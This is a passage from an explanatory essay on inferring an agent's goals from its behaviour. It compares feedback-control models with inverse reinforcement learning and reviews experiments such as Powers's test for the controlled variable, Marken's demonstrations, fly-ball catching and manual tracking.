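The plain controller never needs its full force, so its row in the table is unchanged. The divided agent still resists disturbances at either end, though less well than it did without the limit. Between about 16.7 and 23.3 it does not resist at all, and x goes wherever the disturbance takes it. Powers's human example is someone who wants both to be nice and to stand up for himself. He says something cutting when he notices that someone is manipulating him into being friendly. If he is provoked into defending himself, he feels remorse and softens what he said with an apologetic giggle. The rest of the time, he goes along with his circumstances.

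A dead zone doesn't prove conflict. An ordinary on-off thermostat has one too, because it ignores small errors. Inside its dead zone, the divided agent exerts full force in both directions, while the thermostat is idle, so an observer who can measure total effort as well as its net result can tell them apart. Milder conflicts may be undetectable. The outputs of two controllers with reference values of 18 and 22 also add up to 180 − 9x, and neither controller comes near its limit in this range of disturbances.

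### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Researchers have worked out which goals are consistent with observed behaviour in much more detail for utility maximizers than for feedback controllers. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour that is roughly optimal for it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. Such a function must satisfy one inequality for each situation and each alternative action. Each inequality requires the agent's action to do at least as well as the alternative, counting all later rewards. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies these inequalities, because every action then does equally well.

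Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the harmless part of this ambiguity from the rest. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, only changes the units and doesn't affect behaviour in any environment. Other ambiguities come from observing the agent in too few environments. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square called X. Perhaps only X is rewarding, or perhaps another square, Y, is slightly rewarding too and the agent passes through it whenever doing so adds no steps. Moving the walls shows that Y does matter, and another layout shows that the agent prefers Y when Y is at most four steps away and X is at least eleven.

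Amin and Singh prove that a few experiments are enough to infer an agent's goals if the experimenter can design any environment. In the first experiments, the agent chooses between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament, until the best and worst states are known. In the later ones, it chooses between staying in a given state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. Since one environment can hold many such choices at once, about 20 experiments would be enough to estimate the values of 100 states to within one percent of the range between best and worst.

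A real experimenter has fewer options. Amin and Singh simulated mazes of 100 squares in which they could change only the walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the estimated value of at least one square was off by more than 5, even with the best combination of maze and settings. They had better results when they chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

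Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, solved the problem for agents whose choices are noisy, so that they usually but not always take the better option. Noise helps the observer, because the frequency of a choice shows how close the options were. But even if the observer knows these frequencies perfectly, the reward can be any function of the form

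f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here π(a|s) is the frequency of action a in state s, λ is the amount of noise, γ is the discount factor, and T gives the probability of each next state s′. The function v assigns a long-run value to each state. The observer can choose v freely, so one number per state remains unknown.

The split between what the agent enjoys now and what it expects later remains unknown. Suppose someone takes a biscuit half the time and an apple half the time. The two may be equally good, with no later consequences, or the biscuit may be worth 9 more today but cause a stomach ache worth −10 tomorrow, which a discount factor of 0.9 reduces to −9. Both explanations predict the same choices for this person, but not for someone with the same tastes and a discount factor of 0.5. With λ at 1, the first explanation still predicts biscuits half the time, while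 the second predicts them 98 percent of the time. The predictions would also differ if the person had a remedy for stomach ache. Cao and colleagues note that many popular methods in effect assume that the agent is short-sighted, which here would select the first explanation without any evidence.

Their main positive result is that observing behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to an added constant. The reward comes from solving a set of linear equations, and in practice, if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the observed frequencies become large errors in the reward.

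Recent work has mostly extended these results. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the same ambiguity remains with infinitely many states and actions, and adds an obvious further ambiguity, since behaviour gives no information about situations the agent never reaches. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses among the rewards that still fit the behaviour by preferring ones with a simple structure, which is an assumption about the agent rather than evidence. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives two small grid worlds with the same kinds of squares in different layouts. What a learner infers in one carries over to the other, but not vice versa, so the choice of environment matters when an observer can use only one.

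### Telling preferences from mistakes

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its rewards into actions, and that the agent does so either perfectly or with a known kind of noise. But people procrastinate, misremember and misjudge odds in systematic ways, not at random. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer without knowing what mistakes the agent makes.

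They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into a policy, including all its biases. The observer sees only the policy. Any reward function at all is compatible with it, given a suitable planner. Three absurd pairs always fit:

- a reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that ignores rewards and simply follows the policy;
- a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the best immediate reward;
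- the negative of that reward, with a planner that takes the worst.

Watching the agent in more environments can't rule these pairs out, because the planner can behave in any way in the new environments too. The paper's surprising result is that preferring the simplest pair doesn't rule them out either, where simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the policy, so any pair that fits must contain enough information to do so. A few lines of code can turn a policy into any of the absurd pairs, which makes them about as short as any pair that fits can be. Any sensible pair also has a counterpart of almost the same length, with the reward and the planner both reversed, which describes an agent that hates everything it seems to like and always fails to avoid it.

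Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any pairing of preferences with a way of acting on them has a twin that has the opposite preferences, predicts the same behaviour and is almost as simple. How close "almost" is depends on the programming language. They also conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer than the absurd ones, arguing that it has to state how strong each bias is. Even if this conjecture is wrong, simplicity can't choose between a person's preferences and their exact opposite. People agree fairly well about what others want, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about preferences and rationality that they did not learn from observation.

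The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar view in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to use these to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and he considers it wide open. More accurate prediction doesn't help, because a perfect predictor also reproduces the person's mistakes. To do better than the person, an assistant needs a theory of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Christiano thinks simple theories of this kind are good enough for a narrow task like driving from A to B, but probably not for designing a city.

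A nearly correct theory of mistakes can also mislead. Suppose the effect of action doubles, as in the earlier example, but a maximizer doesn't notice and keeps its old rule. An observer who assumes that it has noticed will infer from x = 18.95 that the agent puts a weight of 4.5 on deviations in x, half the true weight of 9. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which errors of this kind the standard models of behaviour can tolerate, both for optimal agents and for agents with two common kinds of noise. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved. This supports working on better models, but it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because in a simulation the experimenter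 already knows what the agent wants.

*Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* studies a utility-based agent similar to the divided agent. Its impulsive system prefers a donut to a kale smoothie by 1 point, and its reflective system prefers the kale by 2. Overruling the impulse carries a penalty for each point of the impulsive system's preference. If that penalty is between 2 and 3.3, the agent eats the donut when choosing for now and orders kale when choosing for tomorrow. (The upper limit depends on the systems' discount factors, here 0.6 for the impulsive system and 0.99 for the reflective one.) In a grid world, such an agent may take a long detour to stay out of reach of the donut. A standard method that assumes one stable reward function can misinterpret this behaviour and recommend changes that make the agent worse off. The paper's own method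 does better, but "worse off" can be defined only by stipulating that the reflective system's preferences are the real ones, which is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say the observer must supply.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) makes good use of such an assumption. Its method uses observations of several imperfect agents with the same goal. Each agent has a declared level of imperfection, which limits how badly it can perform under the true reward. Adding an agent can narrow the set of possible rewards but never widen it, and under suitable conditions the method works even if none of the agents is close to optimal. But someone has to declare the levels, since they can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

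### Identifying a controller inside its loop

Engineers study a related problem called closed-loop identification, which means estimating the parts of a feedback loop from data recorded while the loop runs. They usually want to identify the process that the controller acts on, while someone inferring a goal wants to identify the controller. Both tasks are difficult for the same reason: the controller and the process affect each other.

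Take the plain controller again, and let its reference value r drift. Solving the loop gives

x = (9r + d)/10

u = 9(r − d)/10

An observer who doesn't know about the drift plots u against x and fits a line. If only the disturbance varies, the slope is −9, which correctly gives the gain. If only the reference value varies, the slope is +1, which describes only the environment. When both vary independently, the slope falls between these values. If the reference value varies a tenth as widely as the disturbance, the slope is −4.5 and the gain looks half as large as it is. If it varies a third as widely, the slope is zero and the agent seems to be ignoring x.

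*Identification of processes in closed loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1977) traces the confusion in its field to the failure of certain common methods when the process is under feedback, and shows that other methods can succeed. *Closed-loop identification revisited* (Forssell and Ljung, 1999) puts the main methods into one framework. Its companion paper, *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification* (Ljung and Forssell, 1999), explains that the most direct method can give biased answers because feedback carries noise from the output into the input. A good enough model of the noise removes the bias.

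The observer can also add a disturbance of known size. Each unit moves x by 0.1 and u by −0.9, so the ratio of the change in u to the change in x is −9. Drift in the reference value doesn't affect this ratio, provided the added disturbance is unrelated to the drift. Statisticians call such a disturbance an instrument. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) uses an injected signal this way to identify a process without knowing its controller, and finds that some controllers stabilize the process well but make the instrument weak, so the engineer needs more data. Estimating the gain of a good controller is difficult for a similar reason, since with a gain of 99 the same disturbance would move x by only 0.01.

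Inference also depends on which signals the observer can see. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives an example of a process whose parameters can be identified when it runs alone but not when it runs in a loop with an unknown controller. Similarly, someone who can turn the thermostat's dial but sees only the room's temperature can work out the product of the gain and the heater's strength, but can't tell a gain of 9 with a weak heater from a gain of 4.5 with a heater twice as strong.

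### When the evidence of control disappears

An observer who tries to identify the quantity an agent controls by looking for correlations with its actions can be badly misled. In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) simulated a controller whose action builds up for as long as any error lasts, with a constant reference value and a slowly varying disturbance. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the action had almost no correlation with the sensed quantity (0.002), although each directly causes the other. It had an almost perfect negative correlation with the disturbance (−0.999), which the controller cannot sense.

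The zero correlation results from how the controller works, so more data would not remove it. The error sets the rate at which the action changes, so with a constant reference value, the sensed quantity follows that rate. Over any period in which the action returns to its starting value, it rises through each level as often as it falls through it, so its correlation with its own rate of change is exactly zero. When Kennaway also let the reference value vary, the action had a correlation of about 0.7 or −0.7 with every other variable except the error, the only one that directly drives it.

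Some controllers hide their variable less completely. In the plain controller with a steady reference value, u and x lie exactly on a line, so their correlation is −1. But x moves so little that small measurement errors can hide the connection. Suppose the disturbance typically varies by 10 units and the observer's readings of x are off by about 1. The correlation falls to −0.7 for a gain of 9, and to −0.1 for a gain of 99. The better the agent controls a quantity, the less likely a search for correlations is to find it. People who keep a cursor on a target show the same pattern, according to Marken's online demonstration *Stimulus-Response vs. Control*.

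Kennaway's result is a problem for programs that infer causes from passive data, because most of them assume that causally linked variables will correlate. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) drops most of this assumption and proves that experiments that force a variable to a chosen value can recover the causal structure, under a mild condition that allows for pathways that cancel out. With the plain controller, forcing x to 15 would produce an effort of 45 and forcing it to 25 would produce −45, which is enough to calculate both the gain and the reference value.

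A controlled variable is hard to force, however, because the agent resists. As Kennaway says, the experimenter either fails to fix the value, and so only adds another disturbance, or overpowers the agent and sees it in a state that may be quite unlike its normal one. Weinberger similarly points out that the governor works only as long as nobody fixes the engine's speed. The test for the controlled variable is more useful for detecting control, because it needs only a disturbance that the agent can handle. Whatever changes to cancel the disturbance is then probably the agent's action.

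### Where the ambiguity goes

Much of the control model's advantage over reward inference comes from considering fewer possible goals. The observer has to find only one quantity and one level, and a few disturbances can show that a guess is wrong. A maximizer whose utility has to take the form −(q(x − r)² + u²) is just as easy to identify. Two readings of x and u are enough to give q = 9 and r = 20, with no more ambiguity than for the plain controller. Reward functions become hard to identify when the observer allows them to take any value in any state.

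In the control model, the remaining ambiguity is mostly about which variable the agent controls. An agent that holds x near 20 also holds x² near 400, which is harmless because it is the same goal in other units. But the agent may be controlling x + y, where y has not changed so far. If y rises by 5, that agent will lower x to about 15. The observer can test for this by changing y, but must first think of y, and no complete list of candidates exists. Kennaway concedes that what a controller senses may only be close to what the experimenter measures.

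Choosing the variable is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning too, because it has to begin with a list of states. Cao and colleagues can say exactly what remains unknown about a reward function only because they take the states as given. If the list leaves out y, no reward function defined on it will explain why x fell. An unrestricted reward function also adds further problems. This is a reason to try the control model first when an agent seems to be holding something steady. The reason is weaker when nothing is obviously steady, because the control model then gives little guidance on where to look.

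Mistakes are also a problem for the control model. The pushed controller could be an agent with a goal of 0 and a large, constant bias, while the plain controller has a goal of 20 and no bias. An observer can't distinguish the two by applying disturbances, which is the same problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe for planners and rewards.

How much this matters depends on how the observer will use the answer. Skalse and Abate distinguish inferring a reward to imitate an agent, where it need not be the true one, from inferring it to learn what the agent actually wants. The plain, pushed and divided agents are interchangeable for predicting how x will respond to disturbances, or to a stronger heater, until one of them reaches a limit. But the differences between them matter to an assistant that can set x. Holding x at 20 would match the plain controller's reference value, but it would leave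 each half of the divided agent 10 units from its reference value and the pushed controller 20 units from its own.

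## Disturbance experiments: finding what a person is controlling

Before an observer can ask what level an agent wants, she has to know which quantity the agent cares about. The test for the controlled variable is a procedure for finding out. Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, set it out in nine steps for the readers of a home-computing magazine. They reduce to six:

1. Propose a variable that the agent might be controlling.
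2. Predict how far a disturbance would move that variable if nothing opposed it.
3. Apply the disturbance, in various sizes and directions.
4. Compare the actual movement with the prediction. If they are about equal, stop, because there is no sign of control.
5. If the variable moved much less than predicted, find what opposed the disturbance and check that it was the agent's own action.
6. Block the agent's sensing of the variable and check that the opposition ends.

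A ball in a bowl passes the first four steps. Suppose the ball weighs 100 grams and the bowl curves with a radius of 20 cm. An observer who hasn't noticed the bowl predicts that a steady sideways push of 0.1 newtons will send the ball rolling away. Instead, the ball moves about 2 cm and stops, then rolls back when the push ends. For small movements, the returning force is proportional to the ball's distance from the bottom, which is the thermostat's rule, u = k × e, so measurements of push and position would fit a feedback controller very well.

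Step 5 raises the first doubt that the ball is controlling its position, because the opposing force comes from the side of the bowl and the ball does nothing. Step 6 rules out treating the ball and bowl together as the agent, since neither has a sensor to block and the ball rolls back just as well in the dark.

Powers makes the same point with a statue that is hard to push over because an iron rod props it up. He then imagines a statue whose base tilts against every push, driven by motors with wires running to a black box. The observer assumes that the box is monitoring the statue's angle and covers a nearby photocell. The floodlights come on, and the statue still resists. The real sensors turn out to be strain gauges in the base, and when the observer disconnects them, the statue tilts. So the box was controlling where the statue's weight pressed on the base, which is related to its angle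 but isn't the same thing. Step 6 therefore helps to identify the variable as well as to rule out bowls. (An angry groundskeeper then arrests the observer, who has discovered a second control system.)

Step 6 is less decisive with people. Gorder (2013) reports an experiment in which blindfolded people intercepted a running ball carrier using the same strategy as people who could see. An observer who relied on the blindfold to block sensing would have wrongly concluded that nobody was controlling anything. Bosco, Delle Monache and Lacquaniti (2012), in *Catching What We Can't See*, hid a simulated fly ball for its last 0.75 to 1.25 seconds, and they suggest that people may bridge such gaps with short-term memory and an implicit knowledge of how things fall. A convincing block has to cover every sense the agent could use and last longer than the agent can rely on memory.

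### Marken's demonstrations

In Powers's experiment, three cursors drift across a screen, each with its own slow disturbance, and one handle moves all three. A person picks a cursor and uses the handle to hold it still. With a practised person, the handle's movements mirror the disturbance to that cursor with a correlation of about 0.995, but their correlation with the cursor itself is only about 0.1. Kennaway later found the same pattern in his simulated controller. The person can no longer hold the chosen cursor still if a strip of cardboard covers it.

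Marken, in *The Test for the Controlled Variable*, turned this test into a program that appears to read minds. The user chooses one of three characters on a screen and steers it with the mouse. The mouse moves all three, so a bystander can't tell which one the user has chosen. But the program adds a different disturbance to each character, and the user cancels only the one that affects the chosen character. The program continually calculates the correlation between each character's movement and its disturbance, and picks the character with the lowest correlation. The user can switch characters at any time, and the program should detect the change.

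The method is easy to check with the controller from the previous section, which had a gain of 9. Let r be the path that the user wants the chosen character to follow, and suppose that r varies as widely as the disturbances and is unrelated to them. The chosen character's position is then

0.9r + 0.1d

where d is its own disturbance. Its correlation with d is 0.11, while each of the other characters has a correlation of 0.62 with its own disturbance.

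This works only because the user keeps moving the character. If the same controller held its character still, r would be constant and the character's position would vary only with 0.1d. Its correlation with d would then be 1, however small the movement, and the program would pick the wrong character. This problem doesn't seem to arise with people, because Powers found very little correlation between a cursor that someone was holding still and its disturbance. For an unfamiliar agent that may be holding a variable at a fixed level, measuring how much the variable moves is safer than measuring its correlation with the disturbance.

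Marken's *Control of Size* (2014) does this with a stability factor:

S = 1 − (observed variance) / (variance expected without control)

S is close to 1 for a well-controlled variable and close to 0 for an uncontrolled one. The user sees a rectangle whose height keeps changing and adjusts its width to match its "size" to a circle's. The user might be controlling the rectangle's area or its perimeter. Suppose the rectangle starts 4 units high and 9 wide, and its height rises to 6. Someone controlling area will reduce the width to 6, while someone controlling perimeter will reduce it to 7.

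Stability factors can mislead when two candidate variables are closely related. While the user holds the area at 36, the perimeter changes from 26 to 24, whereas without any action it would have changed from 26 to 30. Over these two heights, S is 1 for the area but still 0.75 for the perimeter, which the user isn't controlling. An observer who had considered only the perimeter might well accept it as the controlled variable. Marken's remedy is to keep looking for the definition that gives the highest S.

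*Detection of Intention* (2012), another of his programs, shows why the observer has to intervene. Three cars trail a red car around the screen. One is following it, and the other two happen to be on the same path. All three look equally purposeful until the user diverts the red car, and then only the follower goes after it.

### Control blindness

Most people who try to work out someone's goal can only watch. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) tested how well people can identify a goal this way, using a demonstration that Powers devised. Two people hold pens in opposite ends of a knotted rubber band, with the knot in the middle, over a whiteboard with a dot on it. The demonstrator, on the right, privately tells the volunteer, on the left, to keep the knot over the dot, then moves his own pen around. The volunteer has to move left when the demonstrator moves right,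 and down when the demonstrator moves up. The volunteer's pen leaves a line that looks a bit like two kangaroos boxing.

Viewers watched a 32-second video and then wrote down what they thought the instruction was. In study 1, at university open days, none of 102 viewers got it right. They suggested that the volunteer was copying the other person, doing the opposite, or drawing something, such as a horse, a map of Crete or the kangaroos. Study 2 was online, and its introduction mentioned the knot. Of the 203 people who hadn't seen the demonstration before, 26 were right. In both studies, most people found the correct answer highly believable once they had read it, so the main difficulty was thinking of it.

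In study 3, Willett and colleagues asked 40 viewers to watch the knot closely and 39 to watch the volunteer's pen. Five of the knot group and four of the pen group gave the right answer. Willett and colleagues conclude that inattention did not cause the failures, which is plausible but goes beyond the data. By their own ratings, viewers in the knot group spent nearly as much time looking at the pen as at the knot. With groups this small, the study could also have missed a ten-percentage-point increase in the success rate due to attention.

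Willett and colleagues also built a model of the volunteer, with one controller for horizontal position and one for vertical. Each has a gain, a reference value and a factor that slows its response, so the model has six parameters. Its only input is the path of the demonstrator's pen. After fitting, its pen movements correlated .98 with the volunteer's, and the typical error was 3 percent of the pen's range of movement.

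The best-fitting reference values were −32 pixels horizontally and 10 vertically, although the instruction implies zero for both. Setting them to zero more than doubled the typical error, to 7 percent. Willett and colleagues attribute the offset to parallax, saying that the volunteer saw the board at an angle, so the knot looked centred when it wasn't. This fits the idea that people control what they perceive, but it is an after-the-fact explanation. Nobody measured the volunteer's line of sight, and the paper places the knot above the dot in one sentence and slightly below it in another. A constant pull to one side would also have produced an offset, as it did for the pushed controller in the previous section.

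### Knot or mirror?

Some viewers thought the volunteer was mirroring the demonstrator, which the paper counts as an error. It argues that the mirroring was a side effect, because the model reproduces it without sensing the demonstrator's pen. This shows that mirroring can happen without being a goal, but the volunteer may still have intended to mirror the demonstrator.

The model's fit can't decide the question, because its equations make the two goals equivalent. They give the knot's position as

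k = v + d

where v is the position of the volunteer's pen and d is the position of the demonstrator's, both measured from the dot. Keeping the knot at the dot requires v = −d, and so does mirroring the demonstrator's pen. A controller that sensed both pens and held v + d near its reference value would make exactly the same movements as the published model and fit just as well. The best evidence about the volunteer's goal is that he had been given it as an instruction, and the model adds little to that. Viewers who answered "do the opposite" had found a rule that predicts nearly everything in the video, which nobody could say of the kangaroos.

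To tell the goals apart, an experimenter has to break the link between the knot and the pens. In the first row of the table, the demonstrator holds his pen still. The second row is based on the assumption that each half of the band pulls in proportion to its length.

| Change | Goal: knot over dot | Goal: mirror the other pen |
|---|---|---|
| A thread pulls the knot sideways | pen moves to bring the knot back | pen stays where it is |
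| Demonstrator's half of the band is twice as stiff, and his pen moves 10 cm right | pen moves 20 cm left, knot stays put | pen moves 10 cm left, knot slides 3.3 cm right |
| A card hides the knot | control gets worse | no change |
| A card hides the demonstrator's pen | no change | mirroring gets worse |

The thread and the stiffer band are better tests than the card. When the card hid the knot, a volunteer who had noticed that mirroring keeps the knot in place could fall back on mirroring, and would then look like someone whose goal had been mirroring all along.

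### Catching a fly ball

Nobody tells a baseball fielder which quantity to control, and researchers have argued for decades about which one it is. One candidate comes from the geometry of a falling ball. Take the tangent of the ball's angle above the horizon, which is its height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. For a ball that travels 60 metres in four seconds, ignoring air resistance and rounding gravity to 10 m/s², a fielder who stands still sees these values:

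| Fielder's position | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the ball will land | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 10 m too far forward | 0.43 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 m too far back | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

If a fielder is standing where the ball will land, the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rises at a constant rate. The rise speeds up if the ball is going over his head and slows down if it is going to drop in front of him. A fielder who runs backward when the rise speeds up and forward when it slows down will reach the ball without working out where it will land. On this theory, he is a feedback controller whose controlled variable is the acceleration of the tangent, with a reference value of zero.

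At least two other theories compete with the idea that a fielder runs so as to cancel the ball's optical acceleration. The fielder may run so that the ball's image traces a straight line, or may use a mental model of flight to predict the landing point and run there. All three theories predict successful catches and similar running paths for ordinary fly balls, so testing them requires unusual ones. In a 2009 study described by Brown University (2010), Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren had twelve varsity baseball and softball players wear head-mounted displays and run after virtual balls, some of which followed physically impossible paths. The players' movements matched the optical acceleration theory.

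Shaffer, Marken and colleagues (2013), in *Chasin' choppers*, came to a different conclusion using toy helicopters, whose flight is unpredictable. They ruled out optical acceleration but couldn't choose between the other two candidates. A model that controlled the speed of the helicopter's image best matched where people ran, while a model that kept the image moving in a series of straight lines best matched the image's path.

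The two experiments may not conflict. The equal steps in the table depend on the ball falling freely, which a helicopter doesn't do. Someone chasing a helicopter would gain nothing by cancelling optical acceleration, so people may control one variable for balls and another for helicopters. In that case, the test shows which variable a person controls in one task, and the observer can't assume that the person controls the same variable in a similar-looking task.

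More recent evidence has revived the theory that fielders predict where the ball will land. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, changed gravity by 10 percent in virtual reality. In their model, the fielder uses the ball's apparent size and motion, its known size and the strength of gravity to estimate the remaining flight time, then estimates where the ball will land, and keeps updating both estimates. A fielder who partly assumes normal gravity will therefore make predictable mistakes. In stronger gravity, the 11 participants whose data they analysed shifted their paths away from the ball, as the model predicts, whereas cancelling optical acceleration should have brought them forward. Adding free parameters to the rival model did not correct its prediction.

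The effect depends on a small misjudgement. The best fit gave normal gravity a weight of only 0.19, so a ball in 10 percent stronger gravity would seem to have about 2 percent more flight time left than it had. Participants also started only three metres from the landing point and never found out whether they had succeeded. But the experiment tested the theories under conditions where their predictions differ. Aguado and López-Moliner say that with normal gravity their model is nearly indistinguishable from the theory Fink and colleagues supported, so the 2009 result is no evidence against their model.

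If they are right, the fielder is still a feedback controller, because their simulated fielder acts to reduce the distance between itself and the predicted landing point. But the controlled variable is an estimate that depends on knowledge of gravity and ball size, rather than something an observer could see directly in the visual scene. Other pursuit research also points to prediction. *Flexible prediction of opponent motion with internal representation in interception behavior* (2021) found that pursuers sometimes change direction before their target does, which they couldn't do if they only corrected errors they could already see.

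No version of the controlled variable explains why a fielder goes after one ball and lets another drop. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, examined whether optical acceleration also explains how fielders judge whether a ball is catchable, and concluded that it doesn't. The fielder has to consider how fast he can run, and perhaps what a catch is worth. A utility function describes that decision more naturally, even if a feedback controller controls his running once he sets off.

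### Evidence from animals

The test suits animals because it doesn't rely on instructions or self-reports. In the 2025 paper *Living Control Systems*, Jones, Grice and Abramson trained 14 honeybees to land on a drop of sugar solution, then turned on a fan and moved it between three positions. Thirteen of them landed on every trial. The bees changed their direction of approach when the fan moved, and 111 of 114 successful landings were into the wind.

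Jones and colleagues propose that the bees were controlling their distance from the food, with a reference value of zero. Their experiment covers only part of the test. They didn't predict how far the wind would carry a bee that didn't resist, and they didn't try to block the bees' sensing. The experiment also can't distinguish this controller from a maximizer that values sugar, which would land just as reliably. Placing the sugar a few centimetres from the orange target where the bees had learned to find it would at least show whether they were steering by the target or the sugar.

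Mansell and Carey describe work by Sergio Pellis and Heather Bell on rats and cockroaches that were trying to keep food from thieves. Frame-by-frame analysis showed that the animal with the food varied its movements but kept a minimum distance from the thief, whose movements acted as disturbances. Simulated agents that controlled this distance produced the same pattern, which suggests that the animals were controlling it too. *Interception by two predatory fly species is explained by a proportional navigation feedback controller* (2018) similarly argues that flies hunting in the air use a guidance rule that engineers also use in missiles.

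### Abstract and changing goals

All these experiments concern positions, angles and distances. According to Mansell and Carey, the method requires that the setting matter to the participant, that the experimenter be able to apply or measure disturbances, and that measuring the variable not disturb it. They leave goals such as maintaining a self-concept to future work. *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery* (2020) finds that models of this kind can capture stable differences between people in simple motor control, but likewise leaves open whether they can be used for psychological therapy.

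Abstract goals are hard to test, starting at step 2. If Lenin controls for communism and someone hides his pen, nobody can predict how much communism would be lost if he did nothing, so nobody can say that the actual loss was smaller than expected. Step 6 is no easier, because an experimenter can cover a cursor but can't stop someone from noticing his own social status. If a person repeatedly restores something after different setbacks, that may suggest he is controlling it, but it is much weaker evidence than a correlation of 0.995.

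The test can still work when a goal changes. Powers points out that a person can make a cursor swing slowly back and forth despite the disturbances, and an observer who guesses the pattern can test for it. If the observer doesn't know how the reference value is changing, the timing of the disturbance matters. The soldier's arm in Powers's earlier example resisted brief shoves but drifted for several seconds as the helicopter approached. A disturbance has to be slow enough for the agent to oppose it and fast enough that the reference value hardly changes in the meantime. Mansell and Carey cite evidence that more complex perceptions take longer to control. Testing for a higher-level goal therefore takes a longer disturbance, which gives the goal more time to change.

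The test misses some goals, even simple and constant ones. The maximizer in the first section wanted its room as hot as possible and ran its machine at full power in all weather. When the weather warmed by 20 degrees, so did the room, which is what the observer would predict if nothing opposed the change. She would stop at step 4 and find no sign of control, although the agent cared only about temperature. To discover its goal, she would have to change what its actions do. For instance, she could reverse the machine's controls so that the old setting cools the room, and see whether the agent switches to the setting that now heats it.

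## Recorded movement: fitting references and fitting costs

Once an observer knows roughly which variable a person controls, she can record the person's movements and fit a model to them. Fitting a controller model gives a reference value and a gain, while fitting a maximizer model gives a cost function. Researchers have fitted both models to the same kind of task, in which a person uses a joystick, mouse or finger to stay on a target as it wanders across a screen. Since the instructions already state the goal, the main questions are what each model adds to them and whether an observer can use a recording to tell the two models apart.

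### A reference value for each person

Parker, Tyson and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity*, fitted one of Powers's controllers to 20 adults. Each used a joystick to keep a bar between two marks that moved up and down unpredictably. Participants completed three blocks of 15 one-minute runs, the third at least a week after the others, and never saw the same target path twice.

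The model senses the gap between the cursor's position C and the target's position T:

p = C − T

The error is e = r − p, as in the thermostat. About 60 times a second, the model updates the joystick's position o:

o(t) = o(t − 1) + (K × e(t − τ) − D × o(t − 1)) × Δt

The cursor copies the joystick, so C = o. K is the gain, τ is the delay before an error has any effect, and D is a damping constant that pulls the joystick gently back toward the centre. The error mainly determines how fast the joystick moves, whereas the thermostat's heating was proportional to its error.

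The gain and the reference value r affect recorded movement differently. Suppose the target rises at 100 pixels a second and then falls at the same speed, and the model has a gain of 5 per second with no damping. If r is 0, the cursor trails 20 pixels below the target on the way up and 20 pixels above it on the way down. If r is −5, the cursor is 25 pixels below on the way up and 15 above on the way down. The lag due to the gain changes sign with the target's direction, but the offset due to r doesn't, so a minute of movement in both directions contains information about the gain and r.

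All four parameters were consistent within people. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was .976 for the gain, .921 for the delay, .920 for the reference value and .880 for the damping constant. The gain differed most between people. These figures describe estimates pooled over many runs, and estimates from a single minute of tracking would be rougher.

It is less clear that the reference value improved the model. Parker and colleagues used the four parameters to predict how badly the model fitted each run. Adding the reference value to the other three raised the share of variation in error explained from 36.5 to 41.3 percent, and they conclude that control models should include it. But this result only relates the size of the fitted reference value to the size of the error. A direct test would fix the reference value r at zero, refit the other three parameters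 and compare the two versions on new runs, much as the offsets were checked in the rubber-band study. Even a real offset might only reflect parallax, the explanation given in that study.

Parker and colleagues then used each person's average parameters from the first block to simulate that person's later runs. The simulated cursor differed from the real one by 2.05 percent of the target's range in the second block and by 1.82 percent a week later. Models fitted to other people were almost as accurate, with errors of 2.11 and 1.91 percent. The difference was statistically significant but very small, probably because practised people converge on nearly the same strategy.

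The experimenters had also set the difficulty so that each person's cursor strayed from the target by less than 3 percent of its range. A "model" that just copied the target would therefore have had an error of roughly 3 percent or less. Most of the fit comes from people following the target as they were told to, and the personal parameters account for a small remainder. Parker and colleagues also review earlier studies in which simulated movements still correlated .98 with a person's own movements a year or even five years later. That result is not very informative either, because any two cursors that follow the same target closely will correlate highly with each other.

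### The delay that didn't matter

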